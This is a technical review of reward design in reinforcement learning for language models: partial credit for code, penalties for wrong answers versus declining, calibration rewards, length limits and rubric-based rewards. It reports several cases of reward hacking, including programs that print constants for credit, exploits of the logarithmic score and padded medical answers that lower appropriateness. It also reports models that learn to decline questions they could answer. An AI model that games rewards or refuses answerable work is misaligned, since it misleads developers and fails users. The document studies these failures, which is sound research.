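In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this reward with the all-or-nothing one under otherwise identical conditions. They trained three models for 768 steps on 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode, sampling 16 programs per problem, and tested them on 403 newer problems. They used both GRPO and RLOO; RLOO subtracts a leave-one-out baseline but doesn't divide by the spread. In the table, pass@1 is the percent chance that a single program passes every test, and pass@16 is the percent chance that at least one of 16 does.

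| Model and algorithm | pass@1, all or nothing | pass@1, share of tests | pass@16, all or nothing | pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Rewarding the share of tests passed gave the DeepSeek model an early lead under GRPO, but the lead disappeared as training continued. The early lead was smaller under RLOO, perhaps because only GRPO enlarges the differences between failed programs when full passes are rare. At the end of training, pass@1 was about the same or lower, and pass@16 was lower in all four comparisons. Under GRPO, either both or neither of the DeepSeek models trained on the two rewards could solve 97% of the training problems, so partial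 credit did not make a new set of problems solvable.

Two variations did no better than the all-or-nothing reward on the DeepSeek model. Giving harder tests more weight led to a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%. Rewarding the share of tests passed for the first 256 steps and only full passes afterwards led to 40.6% and 57.8%, avoiding the loss in pass@16.

### Why more signal did not produce more correct programs

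Rewarding the share of tests passed did give the policy a more detailed signal. Among groups with unequal rewards, 77.5% had at least three different reward values, and 47.2% of the programs in those groups earned a reward between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues therefore looked at the direction of the updates.

They selected 392 problems for which none of the 16 sampled programs passed every test but a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, could supply a correct solution. For each problem, they applied one small update based on the failed programs and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct solution. On average it hardly changed. Updates based on single programs often had a noticeable effect, but some raised the log-probability and others lowered it, so the effects largely cancelled within the group.

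For comparison, they added a rewritten copy of the correct solution to each group, and the log-probability of the correct solution clearly rose. This was almost certain to happen because the copy resembles the solution being measured. The near-zero result for the failed programs is more informative, but it covers only a single solution written by another model. An update could bring the policy closer to a different correct solution without raising the probability of this one.

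Some failed programs earned high rewards for approaches that were unlikely to lead to a solution. One problem was to compute, for each entry in a grid, the product of all the other entries. A program that relied on dividing very large numbers passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. It earned a larger advantage than a program with a logical error, even though the error might take only a small change to fix, while the division program needs a new method.

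To find out how common this is, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct solution. They counted a program as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, was too slow or relied on tricks that fit the tests. They counted it as helpful if a small repair would plausibly fix it. Of the 392 problems, 318 had programs of both kinds. In 116 of these 318 (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of the 392 problems, training reinforced at least one harmful program while discouraging a helpful one.

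The first finding was robust to changes in the instructions and the judge, with rates between 29% and 37%. The second depends much more on the judge. With the original instructions but GPT-5.4 as judge, the share of problems with conflicting updates dropped from 57% to 23%. Some of the programs counted as harmful may also have been reasonable starting points, since a different algorithm is not necessarily worse.

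### Making the last tests count for more

Wang and colleagues blame the large number of easy tests, which they define as tests that over 80% of the model's programs pass. Before training, for 53% of the problems in their dataset, more than 90% of the tests were easy. Suppose a problem has 90 easy tests and 10 hard ones. A program that avoids a crash and passes the easy tests gains 0.90, while passing one hard test adds only 0.01. Tests that every program in the group passes cancel out of the advantages, so the problem comes from tests that most but not all programs pass.

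Their solution gives each test the weight

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha \rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j) + \delta}$$

where $\rho_j$ is the share of current programs that pass test $j$ and $\hat N(\rho_j)$ estimates how many tests have a similar pass rate. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the formula favours hard tests, and $\delta$ prevents division by very small numbers. Ninety tests of similar difficulty together count for about as much as one test would at that level. A separate term rewards passing the full set. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B when it had up to four attempts at each problem and saw the test results after each one.

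| Reward in training | LiveCodeBench (%) | Codeforces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, ordinary GRPO | 30.50 | 31.61 |
| Full-pass term only | 30.64 | 34.68 |
| Share of tests only | 29.64 | 29.41 |
| Full-pass term and share of tests | 32.00 | 35.75 |
| Weighted tests only | 31.14 | 37.62 |
| Full-pass term and weighted tests | 33.07 | 40.44 |

Rewarding the share of tests passed did worse on its own than the all-or-nothing reward, which agrees with the controlled comparison by Li and colleagues. Adding that share to the full-pass term raised the Codeforces score by 1.1 points, whereas adding the weighted tests raised it by 5.8. Of these versions, only ordinary GRPO divides by the group's spread, and putting that division back into the full method lowered its Codeforces score to 38.05. Across six benchmarks, the full method beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 1.3 points when the model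 had one attempt per problem, compared with 3.1 for repeated attempts. The smaller gain with one attempt may partly explain why reweighting made no difference in the single-attempt experiments. Those experiments also used fixed difficulty labels, based on solutions from three models, and had no separate full-pass term.

*RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler formula that also gives more weight to the last tests. It runs the tests in order and rewards a program with $(k/K)^2$, where $k$ is the number of tests passed before the first failure and $K$ is the total number of tests. Raising $k/K$ from 90% to 100% adds 0.19 to the reward, while raising it from 0 to 10% adds 0.01. Stopping at the first failure also lowers the reward for programs that always print the same answer. If "no" is right for 12 of 20 tests in random order, a program that always prints "no" earns 0.011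 on average, compared with 0.6 if the reward were the share of tests passed.

They trained a newer version of Qwen3-4B on problems that included its own earlier attempts and feedback on them. Before training, the model scored 62.7% and 55.2% on two versions of LiveCodeBench. Training with the all-or-nothing reward barely improved these scores, to 64.2% and 55.4%, while a linear reward raised them to 68.2% and 59.9% and a squared reward to 70.4% and 61.6%. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, by contrast, all-or-nothing training did as well as partial credit. Partial credit may be more useful when full passes are too rare for the all-or-nothing reward to work, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

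### Credit for stages

Some rewards give credit before a program has passed any test. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, noticed that programs often failed because they computed a value without printing it. Their reward treats this as a smaller failure than a syntax error:

| Furthest stage reached | Reward |
|---|---|
| Syntax error | 0.0 |
| Valid Python | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
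| Prints any output | 0.6 |
| Passes $k$ of $T$ tests | $0.6 + 0.4\,k/T$ |

A program that prints "0" earns 0.6 even if it passes no tests. In the paper's benchmark of three existing models, about 60% of failed programs printed a wrong answer, 25% printed nothing, and 15% timed out, crashed or ran out of memory. If programs in the last group earn 0.2 for valid syntax, the average failure earns $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.15 \times 0.2 = 0.49$. An honest attempt then has a higher expected reward than printing "0" only if its chance of success is above $(0.6 - 0.49)/(1 - 0.49)$, or about 22%. The best model passed all the tests on 14.3% of problems, and the others did so on 7.6% and 1.3%. This estimate ignores credit for passing some of the tests, which both honest attempts and programs that print a constant can earn.

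The incentive was probably stronger for the model they trained, which had only 1.3 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, 45% of its programs had valid syntax, and none of the 20 it wrote for evaluation passed any test. Even if every valid program had printed something, its programs would have averaged 0.27, less than half the score of a program that prints a constant. The complete reward gives this score a weight of 0.6 and adds 0.4 for code in which a security scanner finds no problems. A program that prints "0" therefore receives 0.76, compared with 1.00 for a perfect one.

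After PPO training, the best of three variants produced valid syntax on 12 of the 20 evaluation prompts, up from 9, and one of its programs passed at least one test. The other two variants produced valid syntax on 3 and 5 prompts and passed no tests. Sijwali and Saha call this a pilot. They had no comparison run with an all-or-nothing reward, and a program that returns a constant can pass a single test by luck. The reported average rewards of 0.40 and 0.41 don't match the staged formula, which would give at least 0.45 with 45% valid syntax and clean security results.

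*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) uses much smaller steps. A failed program scores −10, plus 0.1 for each milestone it reached, such as loading the data or training a model. Reaching all five milestones raises its score only to −9.5. The program prints messages that show which milestones it reached. A separate copy of the language model inserts these messages to make the credit harder to fake, since the agent in training could otherwise print them without doing the work.

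### How much success each reward requires

The general condition lets us compare these rewards on the same problem. Suppose again that always printing "no" passes 12 of 20 randomly ordered tests. Half of the honest attempts that fail crash, and the other half also pass 12 tests. The last column shows how often an honest attempt must pass every test to earn a higher average reward than always printing "no".

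| Reward | Constant earns | Failed attempt earns on average | Required success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 | any above 0 |
| Squared share before the first failure | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 1 for a full pass, plus a tenth of the share | 0.06 | 0.03 | 2.8% |
| 0.2 for running without an error | 0.20 | 0.10 | 11% |
| Squared share of tests | 0.36 | 0.18 | 22% |
| Share of tests | 0.60 | 0.30 | 43% |
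| Staged credit with 0.6 for any output | 0.84 | 0.52 | 67% |

All seven rewards are highest for a fully correct program, but under the last three, a policy has to be quite good at a problem before trying to solve it earns more reward than returning a constant. The safer forms of partial credit stay small until a program is nearly correct, or are always much smaller than the reward for a full pass. The training results also favour these designs, though the evidence comes from one study of each. A small credit also needs an algorithm that doesn't divide by the spread of rewards within a group.

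When the success rate is almost zero, even a small partial credit can favour constant output, and it may be safer to raise the success rate in another way. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues did this for Fortran by adding short advice about the language to the training prompts, and they kept the all-or-nothing reward. Qwen 3 4B initially solved the training problems in 0.09% of attempts, and rewards were zero for the first several steps. Across training, 6.64% of its programs were correct, and its score on the Fortran version of LiveCodeBench rose from about 0 to 15%.

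## What a wrong, withheld or overlong answer earns

A program that fails its tests usually does no more harm than an empty file, so developers can reasonably give both a reward of 0. But a wrong answer to a factual question can be worse than no answer. For example, someone may act on a wrong dosage, whereas "I don't know" only makes them look elsewhere. To teach a policy this difference, developers have to give wrong answers a lower reward than declining to answer.

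### When answering pays

Let a right answer earn 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer $-c$. If the policy's answer is right with probability $p$, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

If a correct answer earns 1, a withheld answer 0 and a wrong answer $-c$, answering with probability $p$ of being correct has a positive expected reward only if $p > c/(1+c)$. The threshold is 50% for $c = 1$, 80% for $c = 4$ and 90% for $c = 9$. A developer who wants the model to answer only when $p$ is above a threshold $t$ can set $c = t/(1-t)$. Grades of 1, 0.5 and 0 give the same threshold as 1, 0 and −1, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the gaps between grades.

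With $c = 0$, the threshold is zero, and even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They found that widely used benchmarks, including Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH, mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They propose that mainstream benchmarks state a confidence target in their instructions, the minimum confidence at which a model should answer.

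Models trained to answer everything may keep doing so even when told that wrong answers lose points. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of questions wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 100, a model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time averages −9.1 points, while one that always declines gets 0.

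### Three grades in TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward that gave −1 for anything except a right answer.

The two rewards differ most on questions the policy can't answer. If a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, the binary reward gives them all −1 and the group produces no update. The three-grade reward gives refusals 0, so training reinforces them. A refusal's advantage is positive whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, because the average reward is then negative. When right answers outnumber wrong ones, training discourages refusals.

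Wei and colleagues trained two models on questions from the CRAG benchmark and tested them on CRAG and three other question-answering benchmarks, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks, in percent.

| Model and setting | Wrong: untrained | Wrong: binary | Wrong: three grades | Right: untrained | Right: binary | Right: three grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
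| Llama3.1-8B, with documents | 54.1 | 47.7 | 18.8 | 37.7 | 52.2 | 44.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B, without | 53.1 | 63.3 | 20.5 | 32.1 | 36.7 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 46.5 | 50.1 | 14.6 | 38.6 | 47.9 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without | 61.4 | 70.6 | 12.9 | 22.7 | 28.6 | 18.6 |

The best-known figures from *TruthRL* come from Llama on CRAG with documents, where wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The binary reward produced more right answers there (60.3%) but also more wrong ones (39.5%). In the averages, accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower with three grades than with the binary reward, and in three of the four settings it ended slightly below that of the untrained model, but wrong answers fell by 29 to 58 points.

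Wei and colleagues score models by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The three-grade reward measures the same thing, so the metric favours their method. But the result doesn't depend much on this choice. In all four settings, the three-grade model scores better once the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.3 times the credit for a right one.

The metric matters more for the claim that declining should earn exactly 0. When Wei and colleagues varied Llama's reward for declining on CRAG, the rates changed in the expected direction. The last column shows what the score would be if a wrong answer lost three points instead of one.

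| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Score, $c = 1$ | Score, $c = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

A reward of 0 for withholding an answer works best when a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, a reward of 0.5 works better, as the threshold formula predicts.

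Wei and colleagues also tried to reward justified refusals directly. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the question as unknown if none was right. Declining to answer an unknown question then earned +1. This lowered Llama's average score with documents from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the labels became outdated as the policy learned.

*TIAR* (2026) criticises the three grades for fixing the threshold for answering at 50% however hard the questions are. It derives a reward for declining that depends on the policy's attempts at the same question, from +1 if they all fail to −1 if they all succeed. The derivation implies that this reward is $1 - 2p$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on the question. If so, the threshold is still 50%, because an attempt earns $2p - 1$ on average. The new reward only doubles the gap in expected reward between answering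 and declining.

### When the penalty silences the model

Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0 to 20, using logic puzzles whose characters either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, about 15% of the model's answers were wrong and it almost never declined. With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model declined about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80, but this fell back to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining every puzzle.

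The average reward for answering every puzzle helps explain this pattern. The model trained without a penalty solved 84% of the puzzles, so if it answered them all, its average reward would be $0.84 - 0.16c$, where $c$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. This is 0.04 at a penalty of 5, −0.76 at 10 and −2.36 at 20. The averages would have been lower early in training, when the model solved fewer puzzles. Once answering everything loses points on average, declining everything immediately improves the reward, and it is easier to learn than choosing which puzzles to answer.

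*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and problems with numerical answers. Before training, 70.1% of the model's attempts were right, so answering everything breaks even at a penalty of $0.701/0.299 = 2.34$ for wrong answers. At 1.25 times this penalty, the model needed 75% accuracy to break even. It passed that within 40 steps, so it still answered 94% of the problems after training. At four times the penalty, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only 77% and 80% in two runs. It had stopped answering by step 80, even on problems it had always solved before training.

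This last result looks irrational, since the model would have earned more by continuing to answer those problems. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A language model uses the same parameters for all questions, so lowering its tendency to answer hard ones also lowers its tendency to answer easy ones. A policy with a separate parameter for each question would learn the right threshold. In one of the paper's simulations, the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half. At a penalty of 4.5, answering earns 0.45 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one, so the push towards silence is over seven times as strong as the push to answer.

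A KL penalty might be expected to stop this. Let the policy answer with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $v$ is its tendency to answer, and let $v_0$ be the reference model's tendency. For a question that the policy gets right with probability $p$, the gradient of the objective is

$$\sigma'(v)\,\Big[(1+c)\,p - c - \beta\,(v - v_0)\Big]$$

The slope of the sigmoid, $\sigma'(v)$, multiplies both the reward and the KL penalty. It falls from 0.25 at even odds of answering to 0.001 when the policy answers once in a thousand attempts, so the pull back towards the reference model weakens along with the reward signal. The KL penalty for never answering is also small. If the reference model answers 88% of the time, a policy that never answers has a KL divergence of 2.1 nats, which subtracts only 0.02 points of reward at $\beta = 0.01$. Meanwhile, the average training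 reward rises towards zero, which looks like progress.

Che and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of trivia questions it usually got right and ones it usually got wrong. The model used its first token to choose whether to answer or decline. On 500 held-out questions that it knew well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. In a control, they removed only the reward signal from the questions it usually got wrong, and the median stayed at 1.000. Training on the hard questions therefore caused the model to decline the easy ones.

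In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps and then began to answer again. The collapse therefore need not be permanent, but few developers would train that long without visible improvement.

The experiments used mixtures chosen so that answering everything would lose points. In the theory, the collapse requires that condition, but in practice the condition doesn't guarantee a collapse. In a second experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B got 11.4% of MATH problems wrong without a penalty, so answering everything at a penalty of 10 would have earned an average reward of −0.25. Trained with that penalty, the model declined 34% of the problems, and 95.8% of its answers were right. A penalty of 1 lost far fewer right answers, which fell only from 88.6% to 87.6%, while wrong answers fell to 6.25%.

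Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model for several penalties by stating the penalty in each prompt. How often it declined to answer varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 points across separately trained models.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can remove the effect of the chosen penalty $c$. If one response in a group of eight is an answer and the other seven are refusals, GRPO gives the answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of $c$. Che and colleagues show that when answers are this rare, the threshold for answering moves to a 50% chance of being right. With a penalty of 4.5, training then encourages answers with a 50 to 82% chance of being right, even though refusing has a higher expected reward under the designer's rule. TruthRL isn't affected, because its penalty of 1 already sets the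 threshold at 50%. For the puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division.

### Rewarding stated confidence

Che and colleagues recommend removing the option to decline during training. The policy answers every question and states how confident it is, and developers apply a threshold only when they deploy it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models to state their confidence with a method they call Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). Let $y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. The reward is

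$$r = y - (q - y)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used to score probability forecasts since 1950. A wrong answer earns 0 at zero stated confidence, −0.25 at 50% and −1 at 100%, so the policy can reduce the penalty by stating lower confidence.

For an answer that is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to $q$ is $2(p - q)$, so the policy does best by stating its true chance of being right. A policy that does this is calibrated, meaning that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Substituting $q = p$ gives an expected reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the policy can't gain by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right.

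A scoring rule is called proper if honest confidence gives the best expected score. The logarithmic score is also proper. It replaces the squared term with a loss of $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. An honest policy then earns on average

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

| Chance of being right | Expected reward, Brier | Expected reward, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
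| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns more than an honest attempt unless the attempt has more than about a 65% chance of success. This happens because the score has no floor, so a right answer given with very low confidence can lose any number of points, and no fixed reward for correctness can always make up for that. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper score avoids the problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

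A larger reward for correctness also reduces the problem with the logarithmic score, though it can't remove it. If a right answer earns 5 points instead of 1, deliberate failure earns more than a real attempt only when the attempt has less than about a 1.8% chance of success.

Damani and colleagues built a guessing game to test whether policies would exploit the logarithmic score. The policy saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. After training with the Brier score, Qwen2.5-7B predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. After training with the logarithmic score, it almost always gave the invalid answer, so it was perfectly calibrated but predicted no draws correctly.

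This did not happen on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy there was 59.5% with the logarithmic score and 62.1% with the Brier score. The guessing game explicitly offered the invalid answer, and most predictions in the game were unlikely to succeed, so the exploit was easier to find and earned more reward than it would have on HotpotQA.

Rewarding only calibration can ruin a model's accuracy, even with the Brier score. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states $p$ as its confidence, the expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, which is highest when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

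The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with key paragraphs removed, and separately on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares RLCR with a reward for correctness alone. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers across ten ranges of confidence.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (%), correctness only | Accuracy (%), RLCR | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, RLCR |
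|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0 | 62.1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9 | 56.2 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics datasets | 72.9 | 72.7 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5 | 50.9 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

RLCR made the policy much better calibrated with little or no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets, though, its stated confidence was still off by more than 20 percentage points on average. The improvement on HotpotQA was smaller for another model, Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

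A policy can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A policy that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% confidence has a calibration error of zero. Its average squared error is about 0.24, only slightly worse than the 0.21 RLCR achieved on HotpotQA. Comparing right answers with wrong ones shows more clearly that RLCR's confidence was informative. The right answer received higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the policy trained on correctness alone.

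Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for declining. It matched RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA, but its calibration error was 0.31 when it had to answer and state its confidence. On MATH, however, Mohamadi and colleagues found that their three-grade models scored higher than a model trained in the style of RLCR when wrong answers were penalized. The two results are compatible, because a model trained for one threshold can be good at applying it without being able to state probabilities. Stated confidence is more useful when errors matter more to some users than to others.

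Because the expected reward is $p^2$, RLCR gives little credit for progress on hard questions. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 2% adds 0.0003, while raising it from 90% to 91% adds 0.018. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving correctness more weight than calibration. They used a weight of 2, which makes the expected reward $p + p^2$, apart from a constant. On the trivia mixture, this raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 43% to 69%. The share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. They read the confidence from the model's internal activations rather than its text, so their result doesn't show that the model would state its confidence accurately in words.

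### Length limits

A right answer can also earn the lowest reward if it is too long. Reasoning models often write tens of thousands of tokens before answering, and training programs cut them off at a fixed limit. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model on competitive programming problems with a limit of 90,000 tokens. A correct solution within the limit earned 1, but one that needed more tokens earned 0, the same as a wrong solution.

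They replaced the fixed limit with one drawn at random between 60,000 and 90,000 tokens, a method they call randomised clipping. For a solution of $\ell$ tokens within that range, the chance that the limit is high enough is

$$\frac{90{,}000 - \ell}{30{,}000}$$

A correct solution of up to 60,000 tokens still earns 1. The average reward then falls to 0.67 at 70,000 tokens, 0.33 at 80,000 and 0 at 90,000. Because the decline is gradual rather than sudden, the policy has a reason to shorten a solution well before it reaches the limit. The shape of the decline depends on how the limit is distributed, and a normal distribution gives a sigmoid. Wrong solutions earn 0 at any length, so the policy loses nothing by reasoning for longer on a problem it would otherwise fail.

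The fixed limit is less abrupt in practice than the formula suggests, because a policy's solutions vary in length. If its correct solutions to a problem average 88,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 4,000, about 31% exceed the limit, and training already favours shorter ones. But this pressure comes only from samples that exceed the limit. With the ramp, the reward for every correct solution longer than 60,000 tokens provides some information about length.

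Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 456 competition problems. During training, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the average number of tokens. It rose more steeply with randomised clipping, so the model solved more problems at a given average length. They show this only in a plot, without accuracy figures. The best-documented gain in the same work, from about 33% to 38%, came from first training the model to check solutions. The steeper rise could also mean that the model wrote less for the same accuracy, which would save computation but not solve more problems.

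The ramp also creates small differences in reward between correct solutions, and GRPO magnifies these differences when it divides by the standard deviation. If three correct solutions were 61,000 tokens long and a fourth was 62,000, training would discourage the fourth as strongly as if it were wrong. Correct solutions below 60,000 tokens avoid this because they all earn the same reward.

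## Rubrics checked by a judge and added into one score

A program can count a response's tokens or run its tests, but it can't tell whether medical advice is sound. For open-ended tasks, developers therefore write a rubric for each prompt, a list of criteria with weights, and a language model acting as judge decides which criteria a response meets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the judge considers criterion $i$ met and 0 if not, and let $w_i$ be its weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard reward as

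$$R = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Faults have negative weights, and the clipping turns a negative total into 0. Suppose a rubric lists three desirable features with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and one fault with a weight of −4. A response that has the first and third features but also the fault earns $(5+2-4)/10 = 0.3$. An empty response earns 0, and only a response with all three features and no fault earns 1.

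*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) defines the reward slightly differently. Responses get credit for each fault they avoid, and the total is divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The two responses in the example then earn 0.5 and 0.29. GRPO usually computes the same advantages either way, because one formula is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other. The advantages can differ when a response's faults outweigh its merits, because the earlier formula clips its reward to 0, the same as an empty response.

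This design can fail in three ways. The sum lets minor merits make up for a serious omission, the judge can give credit for content that isn't there, and many responses can reach the ceiling.

### What a missed decision costs

Adding criterion scores has the same weakness as adding the scores of separate reward models. If ten criteria have equal weight, a reply about a baby's fever that covers fluids, clothing and thermometers but never says when to see a doctor can still earn 0.9.

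*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical prompts and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench, a benchmark in which each health conversation has its own criteria, much like the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that doctors agreed on and that were not used in training. These concern the main decision, such as whether the response clearly states an emergency referral. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat run to track the course of training, well over half of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 steps.

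The trained model's responses were about four times as long as before. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the referral shouldn't get lost in a long text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both coverage and appropriateness, so a difference between judges can't explain the gap. Its verdicts agree with doctors' verdicts nearly as well as the average doctor's do (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

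Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 66% and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. Both judges preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue, and they disagreed completely in science. The evidence for a collapse is therefore strongest in medicine.

The researchers could see the incentive before training, when they edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3, since no criterion ruled that out, and deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9. A paraphrase with the same meaning moved the reward by about one point, so the effects of the unnecessary test and the deleted advice are no larger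 than noise. The biggest gain, 22.7 points, came from adding correct and relevant material that no criterion required. A policy can therefore get a higher reward by writing more, whether or not the user needs it.

### All-or-nothing groups

Their remedy, ProRubric, divides the criteria into a few groups, such as ruling out emergencies, examination and next steps. A group earns credit only if the response meets every criterion in it. Let $q_i$ be 1 if a desirable feature is present or a fault is absent, and let $\tilde w_k$ be the total weight of group $I_k$, ignoring signs. The reward is

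$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

Suppose the policy meets each criterion independently, with probability $p_i$ for criterion $i$. A small increase in $p_i$ then raises the expected reward at the rate

$$\frac{\tilde w_k}{W}\,\prod_{j \ne i} p_j$$

where $W$ is the total weight of all the groups and the product covers the other criteria in the same group.

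Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, three of them in one group. Under the plain sum, raising the probability of meeting one criterion by 10 percentage points always adds 0.01 to the expected reward. With grouping, the same improvement in a grouped criterion adds 0.03 times the probability that the response meets the other two. This comes to 0.024 if the policy meets each of the other two 90% of the time, but only 0.0012 if it meets each 20% of the time. Improving on an easy criterion therefore adds little reward when the policy usually fails the rest of the group. The same is true of the key decision, so a weak policy gets little reward for improving on that either.

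In practice, a language model rewrites the 20 to 30 criteria as two to five short descriptions before training. Each description ends in a failure clause, a condition that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The judge then gives one verdict per description and doesn't multiply anything. The table shows results for variants of this method and for other changes to the reward, averaged over three runs.

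| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, important criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups with the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with four grades per group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
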